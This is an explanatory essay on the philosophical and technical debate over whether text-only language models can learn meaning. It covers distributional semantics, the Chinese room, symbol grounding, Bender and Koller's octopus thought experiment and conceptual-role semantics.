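# Can language models learn meaning from text alone? The debate, and the comparisons with Neanderthals and animals

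## What a language model learns from, and what "meaning" can mean

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers build one from a neural network, which is a set of simple computing units connected by numerical weights. They give the network a huge amount of text and adjust the weights until it predicts the text well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. They converse, translate and answer questions so fluently that people readily assume they know what they are talking about.

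Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether a language model can learn from text alone what words mean, and especially what they refer to. Text gives the model only form, the observable side of language, which can be marks, sounds or strings of characters. The training data contains the word "coffee" and the words around it, but not coffee itself. Scholars face a similar problem with undeciphered scripts, as do biologists with whale calls. An imagined archive of Neanderthal speech, with no speaker left to ask, would pose it too. Much of the disagreement comes from differences over what the training consists of and which of several things people mean by "meaning".

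### Next-token prediction

Software first splits the sentence "The coffee is cold." into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given "The coffee is", the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. In Millière and Buckner's account (*The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026), each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token occurs. The embeddings pass through many layers, and at each layer an operation called attention adds to each token's numbers some information from the other tokens, weighted by their relevance. By the end, the numbers for "is" reflect that this "is" follows "the coffee".

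Suppose the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.30, "cold" 0.10 and "purple" almost nothing, and the text continues with "cold". The training procedure computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, here −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. If this raises the probability of "cold" to 0.12, the penalty drops to about 2.12. Training repeats this step over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. After training, the model writes text by computing the probabilities for the next token, adding a likely token to the end, and repeating the process with the longer text.

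Nobody tells the network what coffee is, but that does not mean it merely stores which words came after which. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, likens the training to the cloze test, a 1953 classroom exercise in which students fill in a missing word, and points out that models are generally too small to memorise all their training text. They need some other way to fill the blank, and regularities about drinks, temperatures and complaints would help. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. The training objective explains how the weights came to have their values, but researchers have to examine the finished network to find out what it does with them.

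### The distributional hypothesis

The standard explanation for why guessing words should teach anything about meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which a linguistic unit occurs characterise that unit. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) traces the hypothesis to the American linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. Three years later, the British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

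Textbooks cite J.R. Firth and Zellig Harris together as founders of one theory. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette reread the original works and found two theories that differ in many ways. Firth's theory fits poorly with the claim that text is enough, because he listed "context of situation" alongside "collocation" among its technical terms. Collocation refers to the words that habitually occur together, which a corpus records accurately. The context of situation includes the people, objects and events around an utterance, and most of that is lost when the utterance is stored as text.

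A small example shows how much we can learn about a word from nearby words alone. Suppose someone counts how often three words appear within a few words of "cup", "drink" and "truck" in a corpus. The counts are made up.

| | near "cup" | near "drink" | near "truck" | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 50 | 45 | 5 | 100 |
| tea | 60 | 35 | 5 | 100 |
| gravel | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| total | 120 | 90 | 90 | 300 |

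Raw counts are misleading because a common word appears near all kinds of words. The usual correction compares each count with the count expected by chance. "Coffee" has a third of all the counts, so by chance it would have a third of the 120 co-occurrences with "cup", which is 40. It actually has 50, so the ratio is 1.25, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.22. This logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, log(P_ij / (P_i × P_j)), where P_ij is the pair's share of all counts and P_i and P_j are each word's share. It is positive when the words occur together more often than chance predicts and negative when they do so less often.

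Doing the same for every cell gives each word a list of three numbers:

- coffee: 0.22, 0.41, −1.79
- tea: 0.41, 0.15, −1.79
- gravel: −1.39, −1.10, 0.98

If we treat the lists as positions in space, the straight-line distance from coffee to tea is 0.31. The distance from coffee to gravel is 3.54, more than eleven times as great. The two drinks are close together, although the only information used to place them was which words appear next to each other.

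Real embeddings follow the same principle with far bigger tables. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the known result that word2vec, an embedding method from 2013, roughly compresses a table of pointwise mutual information into fewer dimensions. They also observe that English words close together in WordNet, a database of facts such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal", tend to appear near each other in text. From this they derive that, apart from a first direction that hardly separates the branches, the strongest direction of variation in the embeddings should divide animals from plants, and weaker ones should divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. The word2vec embeddings matched this prediction. So did the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, uses to score its output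 tokens, although it was trained to predict the next token, without an explicit table of counts.

Other work suggests the same. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces structure in both word embeddings and modern networks to simple statistics about pairs of words. It reports that the structure remains even when those statistics are heavily altered, because it depends on many words together. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) follows the link between co-occurrence and the geometry of meaning from early word vectors to next-token prediction, then examines when such geometry can appear without co-occurrence.

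None of this connects the word "coffee" to actual coffee. If we replaced each of the six words in the example with its own arbitrary code number throughout the corpus, every distance would stay exactly the same.

### Four things people call meaning

Whether that matters depends on what one wanted from "meaning". Suppose a customer in a café says to the waiter, "The coffee is cold."

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out. When a customer in a café says "The coffee is cold," "the coffee" picks out the liquid in a particular cup, and the sentence is true if that liquid is cold. A customer at the next table could use the same words to refer to the coffee in a different cup.

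A word also has a conceptual role, which consists of the inferences and associations that connect it to other words. Anyone who accepts the customer's sentence can infer that there is something to drink and that it is not scalding, and might guess that it has been standing for a while. Søgaard calls this side of language inferential semantics and defines it by the relations between snippets of text. Knowing that buying a car implies buying a vehicle depends on relating the words "car" and "vehicle" correctly, not on being able to find an actual car.

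The customer wants a fresh cup. That is the intended meaning, the thing a speaker means to convey by an utterance on a given occasion, and the words do not contain it. A father could use the same sentence to reassure a child who is afraid of burning their tongue. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Wittgenstein in which a builder shouts "Slab!", which conventionally means a slab, and his workmate correctly hears a request to bring one. They also quantify the distinction by dividing a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means, given only the words, into two parts: the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener knew the context, and the uncertainty that only the context can remove. If complaint and reassurance are equally likely, and the context always settles which is meant, the words alone leave one bit of uncertainty and the context removes all of it.

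Finally, understanding can mean a felt experience. A waiter who hears the sentence and grasps it, perhaps with a faint idea of how cold coffee tastes, has an experience that a person with no English would miss. Whether a machine has experiences is a question about consciousness, and someone who answers no can still think that its words refer to things. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Emma Borg holds that the outputs of language models have semantic content, taken over from the community of human speakers, but that the models lack what conscious understanding requires.

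People often shift between these four senses of "meaning". Someone who says that a chatbot "has no idea what coffee is" may mean that it has never tasted any, or that it could not pick out a cup of it, and these complaints call for different evidence. A perfect score on a test of inference is good evidence about conceptual role, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has tasted anything.

### The positions in the debate

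There are three main positions. The first is that text alone cannot give meaning, because linguistic form lacks the necessary connection to the world and to speakers' intentions. The best-known illustration, from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020, is an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable. The second is that meaning lies largely in how words relate to one another, and that text displays those relations. The third is that what a word refers to depends on the history of its use, so a model trained on human writing can inherit reference from the people who wrote it.

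Søgaard sorts the published arguments more finely, by asking whether models have semantics, what kind, and what gives it to them. He describes each position by four yes-or-no features, which makes sixteen combinations possible. He finds that people have defended only five of them, and he adds one of his own.

| View | Do models have conceptual role? | Do their words refer? | What would secure reference |
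|---|---|---|---|
| All syntax, no semantics | no | no | |
| Inferential semantics only | yes | no | |
| Reference through mapping | yes | yes | a match between the model's internal structure and the structure of the world |
| Reference through communicative chains | yes | yes | causal links to human speakers, for instance through the training text |
| Reference for chatbots only | yes | chatbots' words do | human feedback during later training |
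| Søgaard's combination | yes | yes | internal structure for some words, causal links for others |

The "inferential semantics only" and "reference through mapping" views both place meaning in the relations between words, but only in the second can those relations also connect words to the things they refer to. The two views based on causal links and on feedback are both versions of the idea that a model inherits meaning from human speakers.

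Søgaard suspects that hardly anyone holds the "all syntax" view. To deny that models have even conceptual role, one would have to say that they memorised every inference they make, and models handle new text too well for that. This is a persuasive reply to arguments about what models can learn from form. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue instead that a sentence needs certain intentions behind it to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. Søgaard's reply is less effective against this argument, because making better inferences would not give a model those intentions.

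His claim about reference is also more modest than it appears in the table. He distinguishes strong reference, a tie to the world itself, from weak reference, a tie to some representation of the world, such as a set of images or recordings of brain activity. The evidence he cites supports the weak kind. A sceptic can accept all of it and reply that the dispute was never about whether one representation can be linked to another.

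Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, classify the positions differently from Søgaard and put researchers who insist on experience in a separate group. Some of them hold that shared experience of the world is what makes an utterance meaningful, a view that has no column in Søgaard's grid.

### Why "text alone"

The leading models of 2026 learn from more than text. Many also learn from images, and after the first round of training, developers adjust them using sample conversations and answers that people have ranked by quality. The term "large language model" (LLM) has also broadened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to include systems that also process images, computer code and commands to other software.

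Cheng and Cotterell are right that training models on images and human rankings as well as text sharpens the question of what text alone can teach. If a model has seen a million captioned photographs of cups, nobody can tell from its good answers about coffee whether it learned from the text or the photographs. Human rankings create a similar problem, since they carry a signal that raw text lacks about which sentences worked on a reader. An impressive conversation with a commercial chatbot therefore settles very little about what text can teach. A model trained on text alone is the controlled case, where any grasp of meaning must have come from form.

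### What researchers have said when asked

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Its results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 51% did. On average they guessed that 49% would agree, so they knew that the field was divided. When the hypothetical model also had images or other sensory data, agreement rose to 67%.

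Respondents were evenly split overall, but agreement varied by region and gender. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the membership of the field's professional association, so a more representative sample might well have leaned towards no. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so a respondent thinking of conceptual role and another thinking of felt experience could answer differently while agreeing about every fact.

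A later survey seems to show opinion shifting. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% marked language understanding as something that current systems lack, and they interpret this as a change since 2022. The comparison is shaky because the earlier question was about what a text-only model could do in principle, whereas the later one asked people to tick which items on a list were missing from existing products such as ChatGPT, which have been trained with human feedback. People who left language understanding unticked did not necessarily think that current systems have it. On the same list, 47% of respondents did not mark embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body.

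## The case that text alone cannot give meaning

The best-known argument for this position comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). It responded to claims about software written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which took in a short story and answered questions that the story left open. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger at a restaurant and storms out without paying, for example, the program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger. Some researchers held that a machine running such a program literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories too. Searle called this view "strong AI" and set out to refute it.

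### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rule book in English that tells him which characters to hand out in response to the ones that come in. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming papers "stories" and "questions", and his responses "answers". The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's.

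The person in the room still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the same program, so Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either. Better rules wouldn't help, since a person could also follow those without understanding Chinese.

If Searle is right, fluent output can never prove understanding. The standard objection is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rule book and paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the characters mean.

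Searle's answer is weaker than he makes it sound, because it assumes that a person must understand whatever a process inside him understands. He does consider that one head might hold two subsystems, but says that the English one knows "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But a process that can answer any question about hamburgers in Chinese must track far more than which squiggle comes next. It captures at least something like the word's conceptual role, even if reference is missing.

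Another objection is that a computer could understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and working limbs. Searle replies that some of the characters reaching the man might now come from the camera, and some that he hands out might move the robot's legs, but he would still just be matching shapes. If this reply works, the Chinese room argument counts equally against a machine that can see and walk, so it is not an argument against learning from text in particular. Searle thinks the machine lacks whatever causal power lets a brain produce understanding. He allows that an artificial machine might have that power, but not merely by running a program.

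### The learner with only a dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks where a symbol's meaning could come from. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more characters the learner can't read, which Harnad compares to a merry-go-round. He considers the task difficult but not hopeless, since cryptologists do something like it with ancient languages and secret codes. They can do this because they already speak a language and know about the world.

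Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and that a program with only symbols is closer to this position. People can interpret the program's symbols, just as they can read a book, but the meaning is then "parasitic" on the meanings in their heads. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad calls it, is how to connect the symbols to something other than more symbols.

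People often merge the two thought experiments. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, puts the man in the room with a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the difference matters. Searle attacks every kind of program, including neural networks, whereas Harnad attacks only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thinks the problem he raises can be solved.

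His solution starts from the senses. A person who sees many horses learns to pick out the features that distinguish a horse from a mule or a stone, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once a learner has enough names of this kind, they can learn new ones from definitions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

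In 1990, Harnad suggested neural networks as part of his solution because he saw them as a natural way to learn those features. A text-only model is also a neural network, but it receives only tokens. Looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that Harnad's worry returns as the question of whether lists of numbers learned from text are ever about dogs or rainstorms.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that Harnad's problem returns. He argues that it arises only for theories that treat the mind as a computer working on inner symbols, or that treat meaning as a mapping from words to things. Gubelmann sees no good reason to describe language models in the first way, and he rejects the second because he thinks meaning consists in social norms for using words correctly. He is right that the problem was originally raised about theories of inner symbols,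 but the difficulty remains, because a learner that receives only words can explain words only with other words, whatever format it stores them in.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), apply these ideas to language models. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies very accurately, and it notices which words turn up in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B.

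Bender and Koller think O could make small talk without being caught, because people make small talk mainly for company and the messages need only be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it, and asks how it went and how to improve the design. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the catapult. It has noticed that B often answered similar-sounding messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied with this reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

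Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to make a weapon from them. O has no idea what she is talking about, and A would discover the deception if she lived long enough.

The story illustrates an argument that rests on a definition. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey. One such pair would be "The coffee is cold" and the wish for a fresh cup. To understand is to get from e to i. Listeners do this with the help of a conventional meaning, which stays constant from one occasion to the next and must itself connect to something outside language, for instance through a way of checking whether a sentence is true. The argument then runs as follows:

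1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A text-only model's training data contains expressions, but neither the intents behind them nor the things they concern.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information for a learner to work out what they are related to.
4. Therefore, a text-only model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also predict that a system with no connection to the world would eventually fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because people talk about the world they live in. Here they differ greatly from Searle, who assumes from the start that the machine answers perfectly.

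### How much the definition settles

The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. If meanings are pairs and the data contains only one member of each pair, the model can't copy meanings directly from the data. But learners often infer things they never observe. Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, makes this point in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) with hidden Markov models, in which a sequence of unseen states produces the observations.

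Suppose a shopkeeper's diary records only how many umbrellas sold each day. A reader who had never heard of weather might work out that there are two kinds of day, that each kind tends to come in runs, and that umbrellas sell mainly on one kind. The reader would have found the pattern of rain without knowing that it was rain. They would then only need to match two labels to two kinds of weather, which is much easier than learning the whole pattern. Michael acknowledges that in such cases, knowing in advance what kind of process produced the data helps the learner a lot.

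So the claim that expressions carry too little information needs its own argument. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) reject this claim in *The Singleton Fallacy*. They argue that intentions must leave traces in what people say, or communication would be impossible, and that a model can learn those traces. They are right about this, but human listeners recover intentions from words together with the surroundings, so successful communication doesn't show that the words alone would be enough. For example, the words "The coffee is cold" don't show whether the speaker is complaining to a waiter or reassuring a child.

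Bender and Koller's strongest support comes from a second thought experiment. They imagine training a model on all the code on GitHub written in the programming language Java, without showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one. They admit that the test is absurdly unfair, and say that this is their point, because the data lacks what the task requires.

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret these tests. Michael disagrees, arguing that no one has to tell the model that unit tests are special. When a line of code requires a function's result to equal some value, and that value comes next, predicting the next token amounts to working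 out the result.

Michael has the stronger argument here, but Java is an unusually favourable case. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as a function from inputs to outputs, and programmers can write both down as text. English words can refer to physical objects, like coconuts, that a text file can't contain. The English counterpart of a unit test, such as a question with its answer, links words to more words.

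The definition also determines what the model is supposed to lack. If meaning is conceptual role, the octopus may have plenty of it. Bender and Koller anticipate this objection and accept that a model could learn a kind of deep structure from text, and even that BERT, Google's 2018 language model, has "probably learned something about meaning". They decline to call that structure meaning because it leaves out what people use language for. Their conclusion therefore concerns reference and intended meaning, and someone who cares only about inference can accept most of it.

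Sahlgren and Carlsson use the term "singleton fallacy" for the assumption that meaning and understanding are each a single thing. For example, given the instruction to do a backflip and land in a split, one person can write about it sensibly, another can point to someone doing it, and a third can do it. Each understands it in some way. Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that language models acquire the structural kind of understanding, which developers built them to acquire, and that Bender and Koller's definition mainly covers the social kind, which is grasping what others intend.

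They add that the definition has a silly consequence. A scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables would understand language more fully than a model that reads almost as well as a person, because the chatbot can sort customers' messages into a short list of intents. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot only assigns labels, and that the label "wants a table" isn't itself anyone's wish for a table. The example shows how hard it is to apply the definition to real systems, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that words have to connect to something besides words.

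### Does the octopus need grounding or more data?

The bear is the most memorable part of the story and the easiest to criticize. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who are world-class bear fighters and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could give A excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. Sahlgren and Carlsson give O even more to learn from, letting it read twenty years of the internet traffic that passes through a transatlantic cable.

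Gubelmann also points out that most people would be useless to A, although they know what bears and sticks are. So grounding is neither necessary nor sufficient for good advice about bears. In Bender and Koller's story, O fails because it has heard only two people chatting about their daily lives.

They reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This leaves out the possibility that O could learn something general from the text, without memorising it or having seen any of the things it describes. Language models do handle sentences that nobody has written before, though this doesn't show that they handle them the way a person would.

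Bender and Koller briefly mention a different test, which more text would not help O pass. If someone laid a coconut and some other objects in front of O, it couldn't pick out the coconut. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that a text-only model couldn't recognise a bear or a pair of sticks in the real world. This failure does come from a lack of grounding, though it may take very little to repair.

Michael imagines that O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what "light" or "warm" looks like. O swims ashore and asks A to show it examples from the ends of each scale. O can then pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says O learned the meaning of "lavender" "partly underwater, and partly on land".

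Bender accepted part of this in the online discussion that Michael quotes. She wrote that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine it with the patterns in language and learn a lot. The dispute is then about how large the toehold must be. Søgaard goes further and argues that, for some words, structure alone can determine what they refer to.

Bender and Koller also cite two findings about how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months didn't learn names for objects from a speaker behind a screen, but did learn them from someone who was attending to the same object as they were. These findings suggest that children need interaction, which is a somewhat different claim from saying that text alone can't give meaning. Television supplies pictures as well as speech, so what the Dutch children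 lacked was a person to interact with. And a child hears far less language than a model reads, so a method that fails for children might still work for a model.

### Bears, sums and later models

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. It responded, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the plea as a scene in which a survivalist gives advice, and collected five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommended taking a stick, punching the bear and running to the store. In another, he said to place the sticks over one's head to stop feeling fear. A third included the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news report about a captured bear.

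Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

That last claim turned out to be wrong within months. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, which had also learned from text alone. It got the arithmetic right and, after some careful rewording, gave reasonable advice about the bear. The chatbots of 2026 can do both without the rewording, but most of them learned from more than text, and Bender and Koller exempt such systems from their argument.

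Michael thinks the GPT-2 tests were unfair. The model had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with a man shouting about a bear may well be a comic story. A false sentence is often more probable in text than a true one. For example, "pigs fly" may be more common than "pigs walk". So a false or useless continuation doesn't show that the model lacked the information for a good one.

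Bender and Koller can still argue that later successes don't affect their main claim. They start from the absence of meaning in O's data and infer that O would fail some test, so their argument doesn't depend on O failing with the bear. And since they say only that some test would expose a text-only model, passing any particular one can't refute them. They can add that GPT-3 may have recalled advice from a page about wildlife, which is very different from devising a weapon on the spot, and that a reader who finds the advice sensible is doing what A did with "Cool idea, great job!" In the online discussion, Bender said that the thought experiment was meant to show what the input lacks, and that whether O could fool A wasn't really the point.

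This defence is consistent, but if good answers can't count against the claim, then GPT-2's bad answers, including the nonsense about bears in the appendix, can't count for it. Michael warns that scepticism can become a "grand excuse" for ignoring evidence. He recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed, and she replied that the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. She had a point, since such systems later scored above 90% and still failed other careful tests, but a sceptic who gives that answer every time will never learn anything from a result.

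Sahlgren and Carlsson put the burden of proof on the critics by asking whether anything people do with language requires "real" understanding. For conversation this is a reasonable demand, and pointing to "a sufficiently sensitive test" doesn't meet it. Reference is harder to dismiss this way, because people can use a word to find the coconut on the table, and text-only models have no means of doing so.

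### Harnad on language models

In *Language writ large* (2025), a published dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad admits he was surprised that ChatGPT could talk so well without grounding. He says that nobody fully understands how it does this, but he is still certain that it doesn't understand what it says. He attributes part of its success to its training text, whose writers knew what their words referred to.

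Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, calls models' reliance on human writers' grounding cheating, though readers sometimes describe it more mildly as borrowing. People learn some words directly, by dealing with things in the world, finding out when they have got it wrong, and learning which features matter. They learn many others indirectly, from definitions made up of words they already know, so indirect learning depends on direct learning. A text-only model has learned no words directly, so on Harnad's account it can't learn them indirectly either, and relies instead on an enormous set of crib notes.

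One odd consequence of this view is that a chatbot can teach a person a new word without knowing what the word means. Harnad explains that the learner must already have connected the words in the definition to the world, but the source of the definition, whether a chatbot or a printed dictionary, need not have.

Harnad's standard for grounding is T3, a stricter version of the Turing test. The familiar version, which he calls T2, requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person only in verbal ability. T3 adds everything a person can do with the things words refer to, such as recognising, handling and using them. Adding a camera to a language model would not be enough, because Harnad requires action as well as perception. In *Vector Grounding?*, his reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, he says a language model that was also an autonomous robot, able to learn in this way, "would have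 a shot at it".

Harnad disagrees here with Searle, who thought a robot body would change nothing. Searle could take the computer's place because any hardware, including a man with a rule book, can run the same program. Seeing and grasping aren't programs that any hardware can run, so Searle could not become the whole robot by following rules. He would be only one part of it, and his failure to understand would not settle whether the robot understood. Harnad also distinguishes grounding from feeling. A robot might connect "heavy" to heavy things by lifting them, but we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.

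In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), Harnad says that understanding can only build up from the senses and action, and that there is no other route to grounding. This claim is harder to defend. The dictionary argument shows that a circle of definitions needs a connection to something outside it, but not that the learner has to make that connection with its own body. Someone who thinks that words carry their reference from speaker to speaker will say that the people who wrote the text have already made that connection.

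Harnad's work on dictionaries also suggests that the missing part may be small. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), his research group treated a dictionary as a network of words to study how many a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions. Harnad now thinks the number is perhaps as low as 1,000, mostly words that children learn early. A person who knew those words could in principle learn the rest of the language from text.

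If O had spent years listening in on the cable before coming ashore, it too would need someone to show it only about 1,000 things, provided it had learned the rest of the structure correctly. Michael would say O had already learned most of the meaning underwater. Harnad would say it had none until it learned what those first words referred to.

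## The case that meaning lies in how words relate to one another

One tradition in philosophy holds that a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words and thoughts. It rejects the picture in Harnad's dictionary research, where a thousand or so words form the foundation for the rest of the language. On this view, an octopus that had learned all the connections between words and thoughts would have much of the meaning before it came ashore, or all of it on the strongest version of the view.

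### Conceptual-role semantics

Philosophers call this view conceptual-role semantics. Ned Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) defines it as the claim that a representation's meaning is its role in the thinker's cognitive life, for instance in perception, thought and decision-making. The view grew out of Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars was arguably the first to narrow "use" down to use in inference. In the encyclopedia's simplified example, grasping "brother" means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother".

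"Aunt" takes a little more work. Leaving aside aunts by marriage, someone who grasps the word must be ready to infer:

- from "Anna is the sister of Ben's mother" to "Anna is Ben's aunt";
- from "Anna is Ben's aunt" to "Anna is female" and "Ben is Anna's nephew";
- from "Anna is Ben's aunt" and "Ben's father was an only child" to "Anna is the sister of Ben's mother";
- from there to "Anna and Ben's mother have a parent in common".

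Nobody can tell that a woman is an aunt by looking at her. A person who had never met an aunt could still learn to draw all the inferences the word "aunt" supports, and hardly anyone would then deny that this person knew what the word meant. A text-only model could learn these inferences too, since aunts often appear in novels and wills.

Other inferences are harder to classify. Aunts are usually older than their nephews, and many send birthday presents. It isn't obvious whether someone who didn't know about the presents would be missing part of the meaning of "aunt" or just a fact about aunts. Block calls conceptual-role semantics "more of a framework for a theory than an actual theory", because its supporters disagree about which inferences count, and about whether to count the inferences people actually draw or the ones they should draw.

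The framework explains some things well. Physics students learn to use "force" and "mass" together while solving problems because, as Block points out, the words have no definitions in more basic terms. The meaning of "and" seems to consist of a few inferences, such as the one from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold". "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet a person can believe that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does. The terms' different roles in the person's thinking can explain this, but what they refer to can't.

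How much of a word's conceptual role a text-only model could learn depends on what that role includes. A "short-arm" role covers only connections among words or thoughts, while a "long-arm" role also includes saying "coffee" on seeing some and reaching for the cup on hearing that there is coffee in it. Gilbert Harman, in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987), defends the long-arm version, in which a concept's role involves relations to things in the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even a theory built on inference has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. Other philosophers accept a short-arm role and add reference as a separate ingredient. So a person can accept conceptual-role semantics and still think that a text-only model lacks part of what words mean. They would have to think the short-arm role is the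 whole of meaning to hold that text leaves nothing out.

### What makes something a postage stamp

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the DeepMind researcher Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They reply to Bender and Koller that the octopus story assumes, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" and "wit", which have no discernible referent. They also understand "aphid-sized accordion", though no such thing exists, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such thing could exist. When van Duijn and colleagues present the argument, they use "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that don't rest directly on perception.

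These examples don't all support the same conclusion. Nobody can see a quark, but physicists use the word to refer to a real particle. There are no aphid-sized accordions, but there are aphids and accordions, so Harnad could explain the phrase the way he explains "a horse with stripes". The examples do show that a word can be meaningful when nobody can point to what it stands for. They don't show whether a whole language could consist of such words.

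Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp, because there are plenty of stamps to point to. They suggest that a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see. A stamp for a very large package might be bigger than a house, and one that people bought and tracked online would have no physical form. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases in advance, so known examples can't determine the concept. Roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The concept therefore depends on the concepts "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes when they do. Once credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew without being told that they could buy stamps with one.

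This is a convincing argument that a stamp's appearance isn't essential to it, but a less convincing one that the meaning is independent of the world, because paying, attaching and delivering are things people do. Piantadosi and Hill say that someone who has the right relationships between concepts can work out what a word refers to. A person who can already recognise a letter can do this. The octopus has never seen a stamp, a letter or a payment, so knowing that stamps go on letters doesn't help it find a stamp.

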